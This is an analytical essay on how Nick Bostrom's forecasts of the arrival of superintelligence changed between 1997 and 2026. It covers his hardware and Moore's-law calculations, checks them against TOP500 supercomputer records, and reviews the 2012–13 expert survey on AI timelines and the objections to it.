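# Nick Bostrom's views on when superintelligence will arrive, 1997 to 2026

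## The 1997 case for superintelligence before 2033

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His best-known book on AI is *Superintelligence* (2014), but his first forecasts of when machines would overtake people date from 1997, when he was a doctoral student at the London School of Economics.

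Bostrom's short paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) outlined the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on one computer, on many, or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it has any experiences. A company or the scientific community does not qualify, because there are many things it does worse than a single person, such as holding a conversation.

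Human-level AI, meaning a machine about as capable as a person, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Bostrom used the phrase in 1997 but did not give it a working definition until his 2012–13 survey, which defined it as a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most occupations. In the 1997 argument, AI reaches human level first, and superintelligence is a further, shorter step.

A timeline is a person's expectation of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is more useful when it spreads probability over dates than when it names a single year. Two forecasters may both give 2050 as their median date, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, while one puts the chance of arrival by 2030 at one in five and the other at one in a hundred. They would make quite different plans. It also matters whether someone who mentions an early date thinks it possible, thinks it probable,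 or would like it to happen. In his 1997 paper, Bostrom argues mainly that an early date is possible, though his phrasing sometimes suggests more.

The paper exists in two main texts. Bostrom (1997) is version 1.1, dated 10 December 1997. The text on his website is an October 1998 revision with later postscripts. The numbers are the same in both, but the wording of several claims differs.

### How much computing a brain does

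The argument starts with hardware: estimate how many operations per second (ops) the brain performs, then work out when computers will match it. Bostrom gets his upper estimate by multiplying four rough figures. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each has about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions through which it signals to other neurons. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains "say, 5 bits". So:

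10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom counts each bit as one operation and gives the result as 10¹⁷ ops, dropping a factor of 2.5 that affects the dates. He thinks the true value cannot be much higher and might be much lower, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to be detectable above the brain's noise. He concedes in a note that tracking signal timing more finely could raise the estimate tenfold, but he judges that his other inputs are too high anyway.

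The lower estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who based it on the retina because engineers already knew how to program its job. Moravec (1998) explains in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing a retina's work takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so it should need about 10¹⁴. Moravec checks this estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which played at about Garry Kasparov's level with roughly a thirtieth of that power. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess.

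Bostrom describes the method as multiplying the capacity of one neuron by the number of neurons, but Moravec scaled by size. Moravec's paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of a thousand. Scaling by that ratio yields 10¹² ops, which the fastest computer of 1997 already exceeded. Moravec had once scaled by neuron count himself and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The lower estimate is therefore less certain than Bostrom's paper suggests, since scaling by neuron count would reduce it by a factor of between ten and a hundred.

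The 10¹⁴ ops estimate also depends on programmers replacing whole blocks of a thousand neurons with something that does the same job with less computation. Bostrom admits that if they can learn to do this only by first building a whole artificial brain, the reduction will come after human-level AI. The first such machine would then need something closer to the upper figure.

The range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second has held up reasonably well, though. Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match human performance.

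### From 1.5 Tops to the dates

Bostrom used the growth rate from Moore's law to estimate when the required amount of computing would be available. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore projected in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every twelve months, and in 1975 he slowed the pace to every two years. Mollick (2006) points out that the eighteen-month version is a later popular form that refers to performance instead of component counts. Bostrom knew that the law was ambiguous and proposed reading it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. He did his calculations with two doubling times, the usual eighteen months and the twelve months suggested by the latest data.

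Bostrom starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 Tops, or 1.5 × 10¹² ops. The paper gives the resulting dates but not the calculation, so this is a reconstruction. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the brain estimate to 1.5 × 10¹² ops, and each doubling takes a year or a year and a half.

| Brain estimate (ops) | Growth needed | Doublings | Date, 12-month doubling | Date, 18-month doubling | Bostrom's dates |
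|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 67-fold | 6.06 | January 2004 | January 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ (as he rounds it) | 66,667-fold | 16.02 | December 2013 | December 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 166,667-fold | 17.35 | April 2015 | December 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

The rounded figure misses his upper dates by one to three years. The unrounded product gives 2015 and, to within a month, 2024, so he seems to have calculated the dates before rounding. But it also gives a date one year earlier than his 2008. He may have rounded the number of doublings up to whole numbers, 7 and 18, which would give December 2004, mid-2008, December 2015 and December 2024, matching all four of his years.

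Uncertainty about the brain has strikingly little effect on the dates in the table. The top estimate is 2,500 times the bottom one, but that gap amounts to only about eleven doublings, which take eleven years at the faster pace and seventeen at the slower. The doubling time matters nearly as much, since moving from twelve months to eighteen pushes the upper date back by almost nine years.

These are dates for the best experimental supercomputers in the world, and Bostrom allows up to another decade before AI researchers get machines of that power. He doesn't say how he arrived at "the first third of the next century", but adding ten years to 2024 gives 2034, which is close. Moravec attributed the delay to cost. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available, so what mattered was when the hardware would cost about $1,000,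 which he expected in the 2020s.

Bostrom himself identifies the calculation's reliance on Moore's law as its weak point. In the revision, he writes that the law "probably hasn't got much predictive power beyond, say, the next fifteen years". He is blunter in the December 1997 text, giving it "very little credence" past that point. Fifteen years from 1997 is 2012, so the window includes the 2004–2008 dates but not the 2015–2024 dates. He says computing power might well keep doubling after 2012, but nobody can use Moore's law to argue that it will, and studies of what is physically possible cannot show when it will happen.

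For the later dates, Bostrom relies on other evidence. He expected silicon technology as it then stood to hit its physical limit in about 2007, but the trend had already continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Engineers were also developing successors: finer etching with x-rays or electron beams, chips with more layers, new materials such as gallium arsenide, and large numbers of processors working in parallel. Experts were optimistic and funding was available. This is a fair reason to expect more growth, but a weaker one to expect growth at a fixed rate until 2024. Even so, Bostrom states this part of the paper with the most confidence, concluding that the hardware "will likely exist" before the end of the first quarter of the century.

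### Software: a "wild guess"

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need a program, and Bostrom was much less sure about the software than the hardware. He did not expect people to program human-level intelligence by hand. His example of that approach was CYC, a database that a team had been filling with facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. In December 1997 he wrote that if this were the only way forward, the belief that strong AI will never happen "would not be absurd". In the revision, he said only that CYC was unlikely to win over sceptics.

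His alternative was to copy the brain's principles and let the machine learn as a child does. Besides fast hardware, this requires a stream of experience, the right learning rules, and a suitable starting structure.

Bostrom regarded the first of these as solved, since cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs already existed. He was hopeful about learning rules. The standard method for training artificial neural networks was backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the network's error. He thought it worked for up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that (engineers have since used it to train far larger networks). He saw more promise in Hebbian learning, where the change in a connection depends only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three such rules, and in the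 revision he added that "we are not very far from knowing what these rules are".

The brain's starting structure worried Bostrom more. If every mental ability depends on its own intricate wiring, written into the genes over millions of years, then copying the brain means deciphering all of it. His evidence against this was the plasticity of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where most high-level thinking takes place. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Young brains can often recover from large injuries because other regions take over the lost function. He also argued that the cortex looks much the same across regions and species, and that the growth that set humans apart happened too quickly, in evolutionary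 terms, for the genes to have encoded much detailed content.

Bostrom does mention evidence on the other side. No other part of the brain takes over for the hippocampus, which is deeper and more primitive than the cortex, and people who lose it can no longer learn new facts. In the revision, he also addresses an objection absent from the first text: whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than humans but lack human-level abstract understanding. He answers that a few simple changes, perhaps even an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, could account for the difference, which could be right, but he has no evidence for it.

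Even if all of this is right, it shows only that there may be little to discover. A short learning rule could still take a century to find. Bostrom's estimate of the time needed is "a wild guess: something like fifteen years", which gives 2012. He bases it on the fact that computational neuroscience hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that its instruments were improving fast. In one passage of the December text he is more hopeful, suggesting that the knowledge might be available "well within ten, fifteen years"; the revision has "perhaps fifteen years". He expected programs to follow quickly once the machines existed. He returned to this in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 symposium by Brin, Broderick, Hanson and colleagues on the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction of runaway technological change. His intuition was that with adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks might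 succeed in as little as a few years, though he added that there was no way of being sure.

Bostrom blames weak computers for AI researchers' failure to deliver what they had been promising since the 1960s, a record sceptics could hold against his forecast. He says that computers in the 1970s had about the power of an insect's brain and achieved about an insect's intelligence. Computing power per dollar kept rising, but budgets shrank just as fast. In a passage he quotes from Moravec, AI researchers went from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s, while their computing power stayed at about a million instructions per second.

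This weakens the inference from past failure. If the hardware was inadequate, the field would have stalled whether the software problem was easy or hard, so the stall is poor evidence that it was hard. The stall is also no evidence that the software problem is easy, and Bostrom claims only that the lesson "goes no way towards showing that AI will forever remain unfeasible".

### From human level to superintelligence

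Bostrom thought that if someone built a human-level machine, superintelligence would follow before long, mainly because AIs would help to design better AIs, which would design better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and thought it more likely than not before 2000.

In the December 1997 text, Bostrom makes the case in two short paragraphs. He cites the feedback loop and adds that machines can copy skills from one another, so one AI can immediately gain what another has learned, without training. The revision adds two arguments. The first is that even if nobody improved the software, faster chips would make the same AI think faster, and after a few doublings this would produce what he calls weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities running at much higher speed. The second is that funding would jump once AI reached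 human level, because each further improvement would be worth so much more. The revision's conclusion is slightly more cautious. Bostrom had predicted that it would not be very long "before there is superintelligence", but in the revision he predicts that it will not be long before superintelligence is "technologically feasible". Neither text gives a number of years.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the feedback loop. In his reply to Vinge, he pointed out that people make the easiest improvements first, so each new gain is harder than the last. Computers had made chip engineers far more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems had grown harder too. Another contributor observed that many human-level intelligences already existed, including cognitive scientists, and had not yet worked out how to make anything smarter. These objections weaken the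 case for an explosion within weeks more than the case for Bostrom's looser "not long". His arguments from speed and copying hold up best against them, since neither requires a new idea. But speed alone gives a fast human-like mind, which falls some way short of his own definition of superintelligence.

### Demand, and Bostrom's own odds

The last step is whether people would choose to build superintelligence. Bostrom is confident that they would keep going at least up to human level, because every improvement along the way is profitable, armies want it too, and there is no natural place to stop. Beyond human level, he can imagine strong political opposition, because superintelligence might threaten the survival of the species. But he writes that such machines will be created if there is a way to guarantee that they will never harm people, and that if there is none, "they will probably be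 created nevertheless". (The December text has "my guess is that they will be created anyway".) He is forecasting what people will do, and does not argue in the paper that they should hurry.

Bostrom also gave no probability for superintelligence by 2033 when he made the case for it, but he did give one for a later date in another essay from the same period. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) put the chance that superintelligence would be created within 40 years at more than 50%, "possibly much sooner". He wrote the essay in April 1997 and modified it that October and again in September 1998, so the 40 years end in 2037 or 2038. The essay also sets a slightly higher bar for superintelligence, since the machine must drastically outperform the best humans "in every way". A chance above 50% by 2037 is compatible with a chance above or below 50% by 2033, and Bostrom did not say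 which he believed until a 2008 postscript, which gave his view at that time.

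## Qualifications from 2000 to 2008, and how the forecast fared

Between 1998 and 2008, Bostrom added four postscripts to the 1997 paper and wrote a second paper on the same question. In the postscripts, he reported that hardware was roughly on schedule, but his claims about AI itself became more modest.

In the first postscript, dated October 1998, Bostrom noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a 10 Tops computer from IBM for 2000, at $85 million. A year earlier he had put the price of a 3 Tops machine at $94 million. He judged this improvement to be in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it.

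### Human-level AI within fifty years

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century". He wrote the paper in 1999, and the journal *Futures* published it in 2003. Compared with his 1997 forecast, the target is lower (human level instead of superintelligence) and the deadline is more than fifteen years later. He conceded at the start that AI has a history of broken promises and that the problem may be too hard for people ever to solve. His main conclusion was that nobody is entitled to dismiss the possibility. He argued that assuming AI is thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite.

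Bostrom kept the range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ ops for the brain but adopted a "conservative" doubling time of two years. Although this meant slower growth, he now expected computers to reach the upper estimate "before 2019", whereas the 1997 paper had given 2024 with an eighteen-month doubling time. He seems to have started from Blue Gene, a planned IBM machine that the company expected to exceed 10¹⁵ ops around 2005. The remaining hundredfold growth takes 6.6 doublings, or about thirteen years, which gives 2018. Starting from the fastest computer of the day, which ran at about 10¹³ ops, would have given about 2026.

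In the second postscript, from August 2000, Bostrom cited the same machine as a sign that hardware was advancing "somewhat faster than expected". IBM missed the target. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*, its BlueGene/L reached 280.6 Tops in November 2005, a little over a quarter of the planned speed.

Bostrom dropped the fifteen-year guess for software and wrote that its time-scale could not be predicted rigorously. He described two routes. Researchers might learn enough about the brain to build a system with a toddler's ability to learn, and then teach it. Or they might use nanotechnology to take a frozen brain apart, record every neuron and synapse, and simulate the result, which would require no understanding of how thinking works.

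Bostrom still expected machines to overtake people soon after matching them. With speed doubling every two years, machines would think over a hundred times faster than humans within fourteen years. He was less sure that AIs designing better AIs would speed up progress further. He now allowed that returns might diminish, as Hanson had argued, and saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go".

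In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to five critics in the same journal, Bostrom described his claim as a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within 50 years. This was stronger than the original paper, which had mostly argued that nobody could rule the possibility out. One critic, Ellen Jenkins, accused him of treating processing speed as intelligence. He answered that he used speed only to estimate what hardware a human-like mind would need, and that intelligence would also depend on software. Another, Jerry Ravetz, thought that ever larger programs would be overwhelmed by their own faults. Bostrom replied that systems modelled on the brain could tolerate errors as brains do, though he agreed that software looked like the hardest part. He declined to say whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the overall risk to humanity, so he was not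 arguing for rushing to build it.

### The 2005 postscript

By October 2005, BlueGene/L had reached 260 Tops, and Bostrom reported that computers had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, about 10¹⁴ ops. He added that a similar calculation based on early auditory processing gave about the same figure. There had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

He also discussed Blue Brain, a project by IBM and the Swiss university EPFL to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail. The simulation was meant to run in real time on 22.8 Tops. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops for a whole brain, roughly a hundred times his own upper estimate. (Scaling by the 10¹¹ neurons of his 1997 paper would give 2 × 10²⁰, so he seems to have used about 10¹⁰.) His upper estimate was therefore not an upper limit, because it assumed that simplified neurons would be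 enough. If they aren't, the hardware dates are about a decade later.

### Was the 2008 postscript a clarification or a retreat?

In March 2008, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he would assign "less than a 50% probability" to superintelligence by 2033. He said he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because in outlining the case for an early date he did not mean to deny that there could be a case against it. He still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

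Bostrom has a good defence based on the paper's wording. The phrase "outline the case for believing" was already in the December 1997 version, so he did not add it later. He made the hardware dates conditional on Moore's law, called the software estimate a wild guess, and put no probability on 2033.

But "the case for believing that we will have" reads like an argument for accepting the forecast, and the tone of the December version supports that reading. Bostrom titled its conclusions "Superintelligence is feasible" and wrote there that any plausible form of superior intelligence would probably lead to superintelligence "before very long". He had removed both by the October 1998 revision, so he was toning the paper down long before 2008.

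*Predictions from Philosophy?* is better evidence that Bostrom changed his mind. In it he gave superintelligence a more than 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, or by about 2037. If he held the same view in 2008, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not must fall between 2033 and about 2037. He could have put the chance at, say, 45% by 2033 and 52% by 2037, but only a narrow range of estimates fits both figures. The 2003 reply also suggests a change, but only weakly. A "substantial probability" within 50 years is a weaker claim than better-than-even odds within 40, but he was addressing sceptics and may have chosen a claim that was easy to defend.

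The postscript probably describes the 1997 paper's claims accurately. Bostrom's own expected date for superintelligence had probably moved later, though he never said so. The only relevant news he mentioned in 2008 was that interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at about human level, had grown somewhat without any major breakthrough.

### How the hardware dates turned out

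Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers by their speed on the Linpack benchmark, and it now updates the ranking every June and November. Its *November 2004*, *June 2005*, *June 2018* and *June 2020* lists show when the leading machine passed each of Bostrom's estimates.

| Brain estimate (ops) | Bostrom's 1997 dates | First list with a faster machine | New leader (ops) | Previous leader (ops) |
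|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | June 2005 | BlueGene/L, 1.37 × 10¹⁴ | BlueGene/L before expansion, 7.1 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁷ (as he rounds it) | 2015 to 2024 | June 2018 | Summit, 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | Sunway TaihuLight, 9.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 2015 to 2024 | June 2020 | Fugaku, 4.16 × 10¹⁷ | Summit, 1.49 × 10¹⁷ |

All three fall inside his ranges. From his figure of 1.5 Tops in December 1997 to Fugaku in June 2020, the speed of the fastest machine doubled about every fifteen months, halfway between the two rates he had used. The trend also lasted well beyond 2012, the last year for which he trusted Moore's law.

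The 2000 paper's "before 2019" date was also right, but partly by luck. BlueGene/L was well short of 10¹⁵ ops in 2005, and doubling every two years from its actual speed would have reached 10¹⁷ only in about 2022. The date held because supercomputer speeds doubled about every seventeen months instead.

These checks are only approximate, because a Linpack operation differs from one of Bostrom's. Linpack counts arithmetic on high-precision numbers, which is more work than handling a single bit of a nerve signal. But it also overstates the performance of machines that calculate quickly and move data slowly. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives three scores for the American supercomputer El Capitan: 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on Linpack, 1.67 × 10¹⁹ on a test that allows lower precision, and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG, a test that moves a lot of data. The highest score is almost a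 thousand times the lowest, about the same ratio as between Bostrom's two brain estimates. No listed machine has yet reached 10¹⁷ operations per second on HPCG.

In the August 2000 postscript, Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure was how much computing a fixed sum, such as $100 million, could buy. Fugaku and its development cost about $1 billion, so $100 million bought roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, still below his upper estimate. Specialised chips provided much more computing per dollar. By 2020 a single graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform around 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second, which matches Moravec's figure for the brain.

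The top speed on the TOP500 list has since grown more slowly. China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about five times the speed of Fugaku six years earlier, or one doubling every thirty months. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), it was still first that November, on a list with fewer new machines than any before it. LineShine's speed is 22 times Bostrom's upper estimate and about a ninth of his Blue Brain figure.

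But the list may no longer include the biggest machines. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute, said LineShine would not make the top five if the large cloud companies submitted their systems. If he is right, Bostrom's assumption that AI researchers would get such computing power up to ten years after the supercomputer centres no longer holds, at least for researchers with access to those companies' machines.

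Estimates of the brain's computing power remain uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. He gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and because newer models of retinal neurons suggest higher figures. Bostrom's range looks reasonable by this standard, though its lower end rests on Moravec's method.

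### How the software guesses turned out

Bostrom had hoped that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them. There is little sign that they did. In 2020, Carlsmith found no consensus among neuroscientists even on how much computation it would take to match the brain.

He was also wrong that backpropagation scales badly. Developers use it to train today's leading AI models, which have billions of adjustable connections. In the 1998 revision he also objected that backpropagation requires the error at every output, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few well-defined tasks. For language models, it comes from ordinary text. The model predicts the next word, and the word that actually follows is used to correct it. Hebbian learning, which he had called "perfectly scaleable" in December 1997, has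 played no comparable role.

His more general prediction, that a fairly simple learning rule could produce most of a system's intelligence given enough hardware and experience, was much more accurate. Engineers built capable systems this way without first working out how the brain learns.

### What brain-equivalent hardware shows

Moravec once told Hanson that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". If so, human-level AI should follow soon after the hardware. Critics usually object that the software might take far longer. In the years after 2005, computers passed Moravec's estimate of the power needed, but nothing like human-level AI appeared, which supports the objection. His supporters could reply that the estimate was too low, or that AI researchers did not yet have machines of that power.

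Bostrom could blame AI's early failures on weak computers, but that explanation becomes harder to defend as hardware improves. Once computers are powerful enough, further failure is evidence that the software is hard to write.

But Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, measured in operations per second. Creating the mind in the first place also takes computation, measured as the total number of operations over its whole training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need more than 500 years to play that many.

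The 1997 estimate leaves out the computing needed for learning, even though Bostrom wanted machines to learn as children do. Suppose that a mind needs 10¹⁷ ops to run and learns at the speed of a human child. Twenty years is about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so training it for that long takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Summit, which passed 10¹⁷ ops in 2018, could have run such a mind in real time, but would not have finished training it until about 2038, five years after the end of Bostrom's window. LineShine could do the same work in under a year. Researchers would also need many attempts to find a design that learns properly, and each failure would require more computing. On these assumptions, the hardware date in the 1997 paper is closer to the earliest date when training could start than to the date when it would finish.

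The distinction also helps Bostrom's case in two ways. A computer that can do twenty years of learning in one can then run twenty copies of the trained system, so the step beyond human level might be quicker than he had calculated from speed alone. As Carlsmith points out, training also turns computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. More hardware therefore makes the software problem easier, so Bostrom's separate estimates for hardware and software were not really independent.

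## Superintelligence in 2014: the expert survey and Bostrom's later dates

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) looks at how badly people had predicted AI in the past and at what experts thought in 2012–13 about when it would arrive, then says where he disagrees with the experts. The book does not update his earlier hardware dates, and the chapter's discussion of timing does not use the comparison of brains with supercomputers that took up most of the 1997 paper.

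### Receding dates and growth curves

In the 1940s, people often expected machines with human-level general intelligence to arrive in about twenty years. Bostrom observes that the expected date has since receded "at a rate of one year per year", so futurists in 2014 still often put it a couple of decades away.

He calls two decades a "sweet spot" for anyone predicting radical change, because it is near enough to get attention and far enough off to allow for several breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Shorter forecasts are easier to check, since a technology that will matter a great deal in five or ten years is usually in limited use already. Twenty years may also be about what remains of a forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had found some support for this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Over a third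 of the 95 dated predictions they collected put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They found no sign of the related habit of predicting that AI will arrive just within one's own lifetime.

Bostrom's own forecasts don't fit the pattern well. In 1997 he argued for a date up to 36 years away, and in his 2000 paper he allowed for 50 years.

Bostrom does not think the failed predictions show that AI is impossible. He attributes the slow progress mainly to technical difficulties that were greater than the pioneers foresaw, which leaves open how great they are. In 1997 he had blamed weak computers. The new explanation gives less reason to expect an early date, because computers had been getting faster at a fairly regular rate, while unknown technical problems aren't solved on any schedule. He still hopes that general reasoning might have a simple solution, since experts once thought grandmaster chess would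 need general intelligence and it turned out to need only a fairly simple special-purpose algorithm. But he adds that problems that look simple more often turn out to be hard.

Bostrom also puts little weight on long-run economic growth. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 246-fold and then about 144-fold. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days, or "about every two weeks" in Bostrom's words. Such growth is hard to imagine without minds much faster than human ones, and some people see the pattern as a reason to expect such minds. Bostrom thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously, and he does not use the growth curves to derive a date.

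### The survey of 2012–13

For dates he turned to a survey that he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of claims of easy progress.
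- AGI: participants in two 2012 conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, most of whom did technical work and wanted the field to pursue general AI directly.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

In their survey, Müller and Bostrom used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided "human-level" because they expected some respondents to object to it, although Bostrom used that term, with the same definition, when he reported the results in his book. They later conceded that "most" was unclear, because it could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

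They asked by what year respondents would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI existed, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or tick "never". They were also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI arriving, and within thirty. Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence is stricter, because it covers practically every field.

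| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
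| All, median | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |
| All, mean | | 2036 | 2081 | 2183 | 19% | 62% |

The figures for the groups are medians. The mean dates are much later because respondents could name years centuries away but none before 2012. If nine people answer 2040 and a tenth answers 3000, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2136. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical respondent thought, but it doesn't show how widely the answers varied. The standard deviation for the 50% date was 153 years.

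Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages. Two people ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% date. Someone who ticked it for the 90% date may have thought HLMI was possible but had a less than 90% chance of ever arriving.

AGI researchers strongly influenced the combined date of 2040. They supplied 42% of the replies and gave 2040 themselves, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. They also strongly influenced the combined 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years, which is well above the figure for each of the other groups. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives "2040-2050" for even odds of HLMI, which represents the four groups better than 2040 alone.

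Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had asked a very similar question in 2011 at a conference on machine intelligence. They got 35 replies, a response rate of 41%, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

### Where Bostrom disagreed with the experts

Bostrom thought the survey's median answers put too little probability on late dates. The experts gave only a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, and he thought that was too low for 2075 "or even 2100". He also thought it more likely than they did that superintelligence would follow soon after HLMI.

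The first disagreement implies a later date for superintelligence, and the second an earlier one. Bostrom gives no figures for either in the chapter, so readers can't calculate the net effect. He also doesn't say that he rejects a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. Someone could accept that estimate and still give a 20% chance of no HLMI by 2100, by assigning less probability to the decades in between. Bostrom describes a wider range of dates for HLMI than the experts gave, and a shorter wait between HLMI and superintelligence.

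Bostrom draws only what he calls a "weak conclusion" from the survey. He writes that it may be reasonable to believe that HLMI has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", and some chance of coming considerably sooner or much later. Superintelligence might follow fairly soon after that, and the outcome might be extremely good or as bad as human extinction. He does not say in this passage that HLMI by 2050 is more likely than not, or that an early date would be welcome.

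The conclusion is close to his position of 2000 to 2003, when he saw a substantial probability of machines outsmarting humans within fifty years. He wrote the first of the papers taking that position in 1999, so the fifty years would end in 2049. His date for a serious chance of human-level AI had therefore hardly moved in fifteen years, while by his own account other people's dates had been getting a year later every year.

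### Objections to relying on the survey

People who think HLMI is far off or a confused idea may not bother to answer questions about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether the absence of such people had distorted the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, and three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later than the median but earlier than the mean. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three replies are too few to support a conclusion.

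Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. The most cited researchers, who had no such connection, gave a 50% date ten years later than the AGI group. If enthusiasm for the subject explains that whole gap, it moved the median by about a decade, and Bostrom's weak conclusion would still hold. But 71 of the most cited researchers did not reply, and an earlier poll suggests that a different audience might have been much more sceptical. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

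Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar complaint in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a senior group, using Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of respondents saw it as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

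Etzioni's results conflict with Bostrom's less than he suggests. The typical TOP100 respondent gave even odds of HLMI by 2050 and of superintelligence within another thirty years, and so would also have chosen "more than 25 years", which from 2016 means after 2041. Etzioni also asked for one answer instead of probabilities, so a fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2040 could not report that. The quarter who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's sample, in which only 4% answered "never" for the 50% date.

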